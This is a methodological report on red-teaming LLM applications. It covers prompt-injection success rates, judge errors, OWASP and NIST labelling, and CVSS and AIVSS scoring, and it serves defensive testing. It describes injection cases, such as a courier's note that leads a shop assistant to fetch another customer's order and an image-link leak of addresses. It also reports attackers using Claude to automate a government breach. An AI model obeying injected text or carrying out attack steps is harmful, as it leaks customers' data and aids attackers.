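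CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are most useful against models that already resist known attacks, because participants keep searching for new attacks. Gray Swan has continued to hold these competitions, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

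### What tests of newer models show

In some settings, newer models resist prompt injection much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the models in the first competition. The figures below are for Anthropic's models because Anthropic publishes the most detailed results. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results in February 2026. Anthropic published its Opus 5 system card in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main results.

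| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
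| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a large improvement over the agents that CAISI hijacked in most of its tests.

The results for Opus 4.6 show why a single security score for a model can mislead. The model never failed in one setting but failed in most cases in another, and the added safeguards removed only about a quarter of the failures. A good result for Opus 5 would be a sensible reason to choose that model, but the shop's assistant is neither a coding tool nor a browser, so the shop would still have to measure how often attacks succeed with its own refund tool, filters and document store.

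Many applications also run on cheaper or older models. In November 2026 tests by Zhou and colleagues, eight of the ten applications used GPT-4.1 mini and two used Claude Haiku 4.5. The automated tools still succeeded in about a quarter of the runs.

### Testing bare models against the OWASP list

*Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested ten of Meta's Llama models. Five were general models and five were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Shahin and Alsmadi wrote 100 hostile prompts, ten for each entry in the 2025 OWASP list. Llama-Guard-3-1B, one of the smallest models, scored highest, at 76%, while two base models scored zero.

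These percentages are detection rates, not attack success rates. The researchers asked each model whether a prompt was safe and counted a detection if the answer contained the word "unsafe". A model can recognise an attack when asked about it and still follow it in ordinary use, or fail to label it and still refuse. The base models were not trained to follow instructions, so they may have scored zero only because they did not answer in the expected form.

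The study also reports no false-alarm rate. A model that called every message unsafe would have scored 100%, but if the shop had used it as a filter, it would have blocked every customer's messages. For this reason, OWASP recommends testing with harmless inputs too.

With only ten prompts per entry, the results by category are very uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected none of the ten attempts to extract system instructions, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 26%. Shahin and Alsmadi describe this model as almost entirely vulnerable to such leaks, but they tested it without giving it any confidential instructions to leak.

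Several OWASP entries, including excessive agency and improper output handling, describe faults that a bare model cannot have. A prompt about excessive agency can test whether a model recognises a suspicious request, but not whether the shop's payment code would stop the refund. The study is therefore useful mainly to a company choosing a filter to put in front of its application. A full test of a bare model, using real attacks and examining its responses, would give the shop a better idea of how often the model produces a harmful request, but not of whether that request would have any effect.

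### How judges distort the rate

Every success rate depends on how each attempt is judged. A fixed rule works well when success leaves a definite trace, such as a payment or a lookup in a log, but a crude rule gives wrong results. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for someone's phone number and searches the reply for any series of digits. With the shop's assistant, that rule would also match an order number. Models can judge open-ended replies, and people can judge the hardest ones, but both make mistakes.

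Two kinds of mistake matter. The judge can miss a real success or report one that did not happen. If *α* is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. It will report 9 real successes and about 50 false ones, for a rate of 5.9% instead of 1%. When successes are rare, false positives make up most of the measured rate even if the FPR is small. The team can rearrange the formula to estimate *α*, but the answer depends heavily on the FPR. If the true FPR were 5.9% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be roughly zero. It is safer to have a person read all 59 flagged attempts and a sample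 of the rest to look for missed successes.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. Across the models it tested, the attack success rate was 19.6% when a model judged the results and 15.4% with rule-based checks. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rates were 29.9% and 16.2%. The gap could mean that the rules missed real successes or that the model reported false ones.

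### When two success rates are comparable

The errors become more serious when two systems are compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. By the formula above, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first, against 90% and 30% on the second. Knowing that a judge is 80% accurate is therefore not enough to support a comparison.

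Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Their more basic argument is that two success rates may not measure the same thing, in which case even a perfect judge would not make them comparable. One study reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, the researchers had generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most successful, while for the second they had generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison did not show that the first method was better.

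To test repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of a set of unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with settings that made its responses more varied. They got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods achieved 88% on the same model. These two figures are not strictly comparable either, because the judges differed, but they suggest that repeated attempts may explain much of the success attributed to sophisticated methods.

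The test requests can also be flawed. In a set of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

Published figures from different developers can rarely be compared. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Opus 4.8 in four settings and with varying numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on its connectors to other services. It also found that Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. Buyers therefore cannot use these documents to rank the three models.

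Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the rate is supposed to measure, comparing only quantities of the same kind, checking that the test requests would really be violations, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. For the shop, which might want to know whether a new filter has made its assistant safer, a fair comparison would meet these conditions:

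- Both versions face the same goals, and the team counts successes in the same way, with the same number of tries per case.
- The testers have equal access, time and skill, and can tailor their attacks to each version. Otherwise the new filter may appear to work only because the old attacks were not designed for it.
- The model, tools and permissions stay the same, so that the filter is the only difference.
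- A person checks a sample of the judge's verdicts on each version.
- There are enough attempts to distinguish a real change from chance.

The last condition can require many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 8% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 550 independent attempts on each version. With 100 attempts on each, a drop from eight successes to four could easily be luck.

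A team can show that a weakness exists without measuring how often an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red-teaming that produces measurements, and point out that much red-teaming aims only to find examples of failure. If the tool log shows that a courier's note made the assistant look up another order, the shop has a finding after one success, whatever the success rate.

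## Assigning findings to OWASP and NIST categories

### What a finding record contains

When a courier's note makes the shop's assistant look up another order, the testers have a log entry and a saved conversation. They turn these into a finding by writing a record that a developer can use to reproduce the fault and a manager can use to assign the repair.

Published incident records offer a rough model. In its round-ups of recent attacks, OWASP (2025) aims to give each incident's impact, a breakdown of the attack, the relevant Top 10 entries, possible mitigations and any urgent action. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, is more compact. Each row has a date, an identifier, a title, a severity, the OWASP categories and a column for a CVE number, a public identifier for a known product flaw. The shop's findings will rarely have a CVE number,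 because its assistant is a private system. Many AI incidents also involve no conventional flaw. According to SC Media, OWASP traced many of the risks in early 2026 to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws.

A red team has to record more than this, because someone will repeat the attack after the repair. For the courier's note, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
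|---|---|
| Title | A courier's note makes the assistant look up another customer's order |
| System | Version numbers of the model, instructions and tools; date of the document store |
| Attacker's starting access | Can edit delivery notes at the courier, has no account at the shop |
| Evidence | The tool log shows the lookup in 14 of 20 runs with the planted note and in none of 20 with an ordinary note |
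| Way in | The assistant followed an instruction in text from the courier |
| Control that failed | The order tool accepts any order number, not only the signed-in customer's |
| Consequence shown | Details of the fictitious order entered another customer's conversation |
| Consequence not shown | An outsider reads those details |
| OWASP labels | LLM01:2026 (way in), LLM03:2026 (failed control), LLM02:2026 (consequence) |
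| NIST labels | MEASURE 2.7, MEASURE 2.10, MANAGE 3.1 |
| Repair | Name of the developer responsible, deadline, date and result of the retest |

The two rows on consequences keep the team from claiming too much. The disclosure label is justified because the order's details reached the model during the wrong customer's conversation. To claim that outsiders can read customers' addresses, the team would need a run in which an address left the system.

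Two of the NIST labels cover security and privacy. MANAGE 3.1, on monitoring risks from third-party resources, applies because the text came from the courier.

### One attack, several labels

The OWASP labels in this record describe different parts of the same attack. Prompt injection was the attacker's way in. Infosecurity Magazine calls injection a vector for other harms, including sensitive information disclosure, which was the consequence here. Excessive agency describes the control that failed, since the order tool would fetch any order for anyone. A manager would have to guess at the harm from the injection label alone, and a developer would not know where to look for the flaw if the record listed only disclosure.

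The failed control is often the most useful part of the record for fixing the problem. No filter reliably stops prompt injection, but a programmer can make the order tool check that an order belongs to the signed-in customer.

Longer attacks get more labels. Suppose the team extends the test so that the customer's browser automatically loads an image link that sends a delivery address outside the shop. Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) then applies too, bringing the total to four labels. The developers could stop this attack by either restricting the order tool or blocking automatic image loading. They should do both, because a different attack might need only one of the two weaknesses.

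Respan observes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between OWASP's LLM and agentic lists. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an independent guide, compares 30 entries from those two lists and OWASP's list for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Where entries overlap in its table, one underlying weakness takes a different form in each setting, so a team that labels the order tool under all three lists has described one missing check three times.

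### Why counting labels overstates the number of problems

Suppose the shop's team finds that couriers' notes, suppliers' manuals and saved memories can each make the assistant fetch another customer's order. It writes three findings and labels each as injection, excessive agency and disclosure, so a chart of labels would show nine problems. All three attacks depend on the same missing check in the order tool, and adding it removes six of the nine labels. Managers would see a two-thirds drop after one repair and might overestimate how much work the developers had done, or how much was wrong to begin with.

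To plan repairs, a manager needs to know how many faults developers can fix separately. The missing check is one. The three routes into the model count as either one more fault or three, depending on the code. If all outside text passes through the same filter, a single change could cover every route.

Totals add up if each item has only one main label. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, part of a sample project, requires exactly one OWASP code for each risk related to the security of an LLM application. Any further categories go in a separate references field.

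The rule prevents double counting, but the choice of main label determines what the chart shows. If the shop files its three findings by how the attacker got in, all three are prompt injection. If it files them by consequence, all three are data leaks and prompt injection does not appear in the chart. The incident records behind the OWASP ranking may have left out prompt injection in a similar way. Filing by failed control would suit the shop best, because its developers can repair the controls. The shop should choose this label before testing and keep the other labels in each record, so that it can later count how many attacks began with an injection.

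### The Mexican government breach

OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 includes an attack on Mexican government agencies that began in late December 2025. According to Claw Times, the attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related AI tools to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. Daily AI Bites' *CATASTROPHE*, a sensational account of the same round-up, puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes.

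Both outlets report that OWASP assigned the breach two entries from the 2025 edition of the LLM list and one from the agentic list. They are retelling the same document, so their agreement is some evidence of which labels OWASP chose but none that it chose well. In the current numbering, the labels are:

| Label in the round-up | Current number | What it would describe in this breach |
|---|---|---|
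| LLM06:2025 Excessive agency | LLM03:2026 | An AI tool with enough power to carry out much of an attack |
| LLM02:2025 Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02:2026 | The loss of citizens' data |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | ASI02 | Harmful use of the tools available to an agent |

Excessive agency is the most debatable label. It usually applies when a model does something the application's owner did not want, but here the attackers were using the AI themselves, and it did what they wanted. The agencies could not have prevented that by giving their own assistants fewer tools. The label makes more sense for the company that supplies the AI, which could ask whether its product should carry out so many steps of an attack without a check. But a general coding assistant needs to read, write and run code to be useful, so "excessive" is hard to define without considering who is using the assistant and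 for what.

Sensitive information disclosure is also a loose fit, because the OWASP entry concerns data that escapes through an LLM application. Citizens' data did reach people who had no right to it, but an attacker who copies files from a government server has exploited a weakness in the server. If the attackers also had to overcome Claude's refusals, prompt injection would describe that step better than either of the two LLM entries OWASP chose.

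The LLM list is hard to apply to this incident because it describes applications under attack, and here the attackers were the ones using the AI. OWASP's round-up for the second quarter of 2025 includes a deepfake voice scam against banks, which raises the same problem. An organisation that classifies such cases as excessive agency could decide to restrict its own agents when it more urgently needs to repair its servers or train its staff to verify callers.

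The NIST categories work better here, provided that the record specifies whose risk it describes. For the AI supplier, the Generative AI Profile's information security risk explicitly includes helping people attack other systems. MEASURE 2.7 would cover evaluating that danger, MANAGE 4.1 monitoring the product after release, and MANAGE 4.3 responding to the incident and communicating with those affected. The AI RMF is of little use to the agencies, because the systems that failed them were not AI systems. An ordinary security framework would suit them better.

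### Appendix A of the 2026 edition

A team does not have to work out every link between frameworks by itself. Appendix A of the 2026 LLM list maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks. Cyber Security News names eight of them, and the ninth is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Their entries are not all the same kind of thing:

| Framework | What its entries are |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of systems that act through tools |
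| OWASP GenAI Data Security 2026 | Risks to data in generative AI systems |
| MITRE CWE | Types of software and hardware weakness |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques against AI systems |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' techniques against computers and networks |
| NIST AI RMF | Results that an organisation should achieve |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Risks, and suggested actions for managing them |
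| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Specific controls |
| AIVSS | A method for scoring severity |

MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation, and the Cloud Security Alliance is an industry group. The variety is useful because people at the shop need different links. For the courier's note, a developer would look up the missing permission check in CWE, which describes that fault in ordinary software. Staff who monitor the live system would look up the technique and its signs in ATLAS. Whoever approves the budget would want to know which part of the AI RMF the finding concerns.

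Some links to NIST follow directly from the Generative AI Profile's advice on red-teaming. Action MS-2.7-007 connects LLM01:2026 and LLM05:2026 to MEASURE 2.7, and action MS-2.10-001 connects LLM02:2026 to MEASURE 2.10. Other links need more interpretation. Linking excessive agency to the Profile, for example, requires arguing from more general wording.

### OWASP's crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, is much larger than Appendix A. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

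The crosswalk has grown quickly. pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version with three source lists, 20 frameworks and a tick for each of the 60 combinations. A tick means only that a mapping exists. Under the project's own rule, a mapping counts as unreviewed until a named reviewer signs it. The shop can still use an unsigned mapping to find relevant controls, but it should check that a mapping has a reviewer's name before citing it to an auditor. The earlier version also used the 2025 edition of the LLM list, so anyone who saved a copy has to convert its numbers.

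Review matters even more if a language model proposes the links. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that models can invent categories that look valid to a human reader. Simple software can catch these errors by comparing each label with the official list. For instance, it would reject MEASURE 2.14 as a label for the shop's finding, because the series ends at 2.13. The check should cover titles and years as well as codes, because a label can combine a real code with a real title from a different edition, as "LLM03:2026 Supply chain" does.

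A category can exist in the framework and still be wrong for the finding. To catch such errors, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests deriving the mapping by a second method, such as following links through a published crosswalk, and comparing the results. Agreement is good evidence only if the two methods are independent. A model trained on the same crosswalk might repeat the crosswalk's mistakes.

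### A link shows relevance, not compliance

An OWASP entry describes a weakness in an application, whereas a NIST subcategory describes what an organisation should do or achieve. A link between LLM01:2026 and MEASURE 2.7 therefore means that an organisation should consider prompt injection when it evaluates security, but doesn't show whether it has.

Compliance software can easily treat the two as the same. If the shop's software turns MEASURE 2.7 red whenever a finding has that label, it penalizes the shop for carrying out the evaluation that MEASURE 2.7 recommends, and the shop could turn the status green again by not testing. If the software instead turns MEASURE 2.7 green because a crosswalk links it to one of the shop's controls, the shop gets credit without evidence that the control works.

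An organisation usually shows that it has met a duty through a document or a practice. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, reproduces the Profile's action GV-1.3-002, under which an organisation should "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them before approving deployment. The courier attack's 70% success rate can't show whether the shop did this. An assessor would need to see a dated threshold and some evidence that whoever approved the launch had compared the test result with it.

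A finding can reveal that the organisation neglected a duty. If the shop never listed the courier among the outsiders whose text reaches the assistant, the attack exposes a gap in its work under NIST's Map function as well as a fault in the order tool. The team should record the gap as a separate finding, with the incomplete list as evidence, because the tool's developer can't fix it and it will remain after the tool is safe.

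Some crosswalks show the strength of a link more clearly than others. The Secure Controls Framework uses a NIST method that distinguishes whether two entries are equal, one contains the other, they only overlap, or they have no relationship. It records "No relationship" and no applicable control for one of the Profile's actions, which lists factors including possible malicious use and new security vulnerabilities. Showing this gap is more helpful than marking another item as covered, because it prompts the organisation to write its own control.

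FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also acknowledges that the mapping from its catalogue of generative AI controls to a set of detection rules is "one-way and lossy", because the rules are related to a control's intent but not equivalent to it. At the shop, a rule that detects suspicious text in a courier's notes would be relevant to a control on untrusted input. It would not implement the whole control, since the same text could arrive in a manual that the rule never scans.

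Combining partial matches between frameworks produces a weaker match. For example, excessive agency overlaps with a NIST subcategory on third-party risk if the tool comes from a supplier, and that subcategory overlaps with an ISO control on supplier contracts. But a better contract wouldn't necessarily limit what the shop's own refund tool can do.

### How renumbering breaks trend reports

Suppose the shop tested its assistant in June 2026 with the 2025 list and again in December with the 2026 list. Both tests found the same 16 faults, and the team gave each fault one label. Nothing has changed, but a chart that uses codes without years shows large movements:

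| Code | June, 2025 edition | December, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | 6 (supply chain) | 2 (excessive agency) |
| LLM04 | 1 (data and model poisoning) | 6 (supply chain) |
| LLM05 | 3 (improper output handling) | 1 (data and model poisoning) |
| LLM06 | 2 (excessive agency) | 4 (unbounded consumption) |
| LLM10 | 4 (unbounded consumption) | 3 (improper output handling) |

LLM03 findings appear to fall by two-thirds. A manager who knows the new list would credit the developers with restraining the assistant, though its excessive permissions are unchanged, while one who knows the old list would think the supply chain had improved.

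Converting the old codes is easy to get wrong because the changes form loops. LLM03 becomes LLM04, LLM04 becomes LLM05, LLM05 becomes LLM10, LLM10 becomes LLM06, and LLM06 becomes LLM03. LLM07, LLM08 and LLM09 form a smaller loop. Someone who replaces codes one at a time in a spreadsheet will merge two categories at the first step, wherever they start. If they change LLM06 to LLM03, for example, the excessive agency findings will have the same code as the supply chain findings, and the next replacement will change both groups to LLM04. Including the year, as in replacing LLM06:2025 with LLM03:2026, avoids this by keeping old and new codes distinct.

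Many records don't give the edition year. The AWS project accepts only the values LLM01 to LLM10 and refers readers to the 2025 edition for their meaning. If its maintainers updated that reference without converting the stored codes, most existing records would have the wrong meaning. A table of security measures by RAND, a US research organisation, gives a year for entries from OWASP's list for programming interfaces, such as API6:2023, but not for entries from the LLM list. The titles of the LLM entries show that they come from the 2023 edition, in which LLM03 was training data poisoning and LLM08 was excessive agency. Excessive agency has had a different number in each of the three editions, so its title identifies it more reliably than its code.

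Old and new categories can differ in breadth even when findings are converted correctly. The shop can move its old findings on system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure, but the new entry also covers tool descriptions and retrieved text. If the count rises from one to four, the assistant may have become worse, or testers may have started recording leaks that had no category before. To tell which, someone has to reread the four findings and count how many would have qualified under the old entry. Some findings from 2023 may also need rereading before they can be assigned to a current category, because OWASP later split insecure plugin design between two other entries.

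OWASP's round-ups changed numbering during 2026. The first-quarter edition used the 2025 list, as Claw Times reports, and OWASP aligned the third-quarter edition with the 2026 list. Counting by code across the two editions would therefore group different risks under the same code.

The two round-ups also overlap, because the first-quarter one runs to 11 April and the second-quarter one starts on 1 April. Adding their totals could therefore count an incident from those eleven days twice. The drop from eight incidents in the first quarter to six in the second does not mean that attacks became rarer, because OWASP selects cases and does not try to list them all.

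## Scoring the severity of a single finding

The labels on a finding describe what went wrong, but not how urgent the fix is. For conventional software, security teams usually measure urgency with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS, which is now at version 4.0.

### What CVSS 4.0 measures

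To score a flaw, an assessor picks from fixed answers about how hard it is to exploit and how much damage it does. Suppose a signed-in customer can talk the shop's assistant into a £50 refund that the rules forbid. The assessor might answer like this:

| CVSS 4.0 input | Answer for the wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low: the attacker has no special defence to get around |
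| Attack requirements | None: the attack does not depend on unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | Low: an ordinary customer account |
| User interaction | None: nobody else has to do anything |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | Low for integrity (improper changes), none for confidentiality or availability |
| Impact on other systems | None |

These answers give a score of 5.3, which matches an OWASP example with the same combination. According to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), CVSS version 4.0 reduces the answers to a six-digit code and uses it to look up the score in a table of 270 entries. Another input records whether attackers already have a working exploit.

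Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The wrongful refund is therefore Medium. Many companies already use these bands to set repair deadlines, which is a good reason to score AI findings on the same scale.

### Where CVSS fits language models badly

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works. This matters little for a conventional flaw, which usually works every time once the conditions are right, but a refund attack that succeeds in one of 200 attempts would get the same score as one that succeeds in 100 of them. An assessor could rate the rarer attack as more complex, but attack complexity has only two values, Low and High, and neither corresponds to a success rate.

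The harm also depends on what the model can do. A sentence that may only draw a silly reply from a chatbot could make an agent send out customer records. CVSS 4.0 partly captures this difference by scoring damage to other systems separately, and OWASP tells assessors to include every system a compromised agent can reach. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection* still finds CVSS too static because it does not measure how easily text can hijack an agent, or how much worse a flaw becomes when one component can read private data and another can send it out.

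*SkillVetBench* (2026) found this gap in "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Data exposure and supply chain findings had CVSS scores of only 1.84 and 2.30, yet both categories received a "Suspicious" verdict on a separate scale for agent risks. In the first, the skill's instructions created a route for data to leave, and in the second, someone could insert a harmful component while the skill was running. A language model made the underlying judgements, so the gap justifies looking more closely at such findings but does not prove that CVSS underrated them.

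Some failures also fit none of the three kinds of impact. If the assistant invents a returns policy, no data leaks and no system stops working. An assessor could call the false statement a loss of integrity, but the shop's records are still correct.

### Two academic attempts to score the threats

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) scored each of 52 threats to language-model systems with both CVSS 3.1, which was still more common than version 4.0, and OWASP's older Risk Rating Methodology for general software. For each threat, they imagined a specific attack on a system with inadequate defences.

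No threat was Critical under CVSS, but six were under the OWASP method. Two threats to confidentiality were Low under CVSS and High under OWASP. Unlike CVSS 3.1, the OWASP method includes the attacker's skill and motive. It also grades damage from 0 to 9, whereas CVSS 3.1 offers only none, low or high.

Many threats also tied, including nine with identical CVSS inputs and a score of 7.6. Moia and colleagues report that most ties involved jailbreaks, because different techniques gave the attacker much the same control over the model. The scores would therefore not help a manager decide which jailbreak to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has since proposed a separate rating for jailbreaks. The rating is based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

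Moia and colleagues describe their scores as "references rather than exact measurements", since another assessor could interpret the same threat differently. They also left out business impact, which varies between companies.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, scored whole routes of attack instead of isolated threats. They considered a hypothetical healthcare assistant and an attacker with one of three goals: to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records or block access to them. They drew a tree of the steps leading to each goal and gave each step an exploitability score, usually taken from a similar published software flaw. They used the score of the easiest step where the attacker could choose between steps, and that of the hardest where the attacker needed several. They added the impact once, at the end.

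In the prompt injection route, the attacker first has to control something that reaches the model. The five ways of doing so had exploitability scores from 2.07 to 3.89, so the attacker would choose the easiest, at 3.89. Delivering the malicious instruction also scored 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact to the exploitability score of 3.89 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, or High.

Many other routes also scored about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of scenarios. An attacker could carry out most of them easily over the internet without special access, and each had one serious kind of impact. They also point out that CVSS 3.1 has no proper input for behaviour such as an agent caught in an expensive loop, so they had to approximate it with the existing inputs, which made different attacks look more alike.

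Nagaraja and Bahsi's method is more informative about defences. Protecting only one of the five channels barely helped, because the attacker could use another. Protecting all five reduced the route's exploitability to 1.62, which by their formula would lower the final score from 7.5 to 5.3. Putting guardrails around the model instead reduced exploitability to 2.22, which would lower the score to 5.9. These reductions are assumptions. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that a guardrail would raise attack complexity from Low to High, and a red team would have to test whether it did.

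### How AIVSS raises a CVSS score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores as inputs, because version 3.1 does not separate damage to the vulnerable system from damage to others. The scores in the two academic papers are therefore unsuitable as inputs.

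The reasoning behind AIVSS is that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. A flaw that exposes a database is bad enough in a passive reporting tool, but an agent might also read the results and email them to a competitor. The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first term, 10 − CVSS, is the difference between the flaw's score and the maximum score. The factor sum determines how much of that difference the uplift adds. To get the sum, the assessor scores each of ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the scores. The last column shows the scores in OWASP's example of a poisoned memory.

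| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses ordinary language for questions, not actions | Ordinary language directly drives tools and plans | 1 |
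| Context | Uses no information about its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Staff can trace every decision | Partial logs | Staff cannot trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
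| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of account | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' systems | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination between agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The other two inputs also have fixed values:

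| Input | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 1.00 |
| | A working demonstration exists (default) | 0.97 |
| | Nobody has reported an exploit | 0.50 |
| Mitigation factor | No defences, or weak ones (default) | 1.00 |
| | Partial: incomplete, unreliable or untested defences | 0.83 |
| | Strong: effective, tested and consistently enforceable defences | 0.67 |

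A red team that has triggered a weakness has a working demonstration, so the lowest threat multiplier will rarely apply to its findings. OWASP sets the next multiplier almost as high as the one for real attacks because many exploits against agents are written in plain sentences, and AI tools can quickly turn a demonstration into an attack.

The assessor rounds the final score to the nearest tenth. The severity bands use the same cutoffs as CVSS, but OWASP warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable.

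### The poisoned-memory example

In this example, a disgruntled employee corrupts the document store of an agent that handles a company's public relations, and the agent then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8. The employee can do lasting damage to the agent's data, but needs high privileges and considerable skill. The ten factors add up to 7.5, and the threat multiplier is the default.

uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 3.06

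AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 ≈ 8.9

The finding moves from Medium under CVSS to High under AIVSS. OWASP's calculation assumes weak defences or none. With partial defences, the score is 8.86 × 0.83 ≈ 7.4, which is still High. With strong defences, it is 8.86 × 0.67 ≈ 5.9, which is Medium. People who disagree about whether the company has tested its defences well enough to call them strong could therefore put the finding in different bands.

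The ten factors affect the score much less. To lower this finding to Medium without credit for mitigation, the company would have to reduce the factor sum from 7.5 to 2.5, which could mean removing five of the agent's capabilities completely.

The score also depends on where the assessor counts a defence. Suppose the company starts requiring a person to approve everything the agent publishes. Reducing autonomy from 1 to 0 lowers the score only to 8.4, while leaving autonomy at 1 and counting the approval step as strong mitigation lowers it to 5.9. OWASP does not say which is right, but doing both would count one safeguard twice.

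An AIVSS score also needs a version number. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an August analysis of an agent payment protocol, still used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the agent's score. In one calculation, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 received an AIVSS score of only 6.3. The uplift in version 0.8 cannot lower a score this way. For the poisoned memory, the older formula would give (5.8 + 7.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.5 if the factor sum stayed the same, so the finding would be Medium in version 0.5 and High in version 0.8.

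### Why the examples cluster near the top

OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its core risks for agents, and the arithmetic is correct in all of them. The first AIVSS column below shows OWASP's published scores, and the next two show the scores with the other mitigation values.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS, no or weak mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
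| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical | 8.2 High | 6.6 Medium |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical | 8.1 High | 6.5 Medium |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical | 7.8 High | 6.3 Medium |
| Exploitation of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical | 8.3 High | 6.7 Medium |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical | 7.7 High | 6.2 Medium |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 High | 7.4 High | 5.9 Medium |
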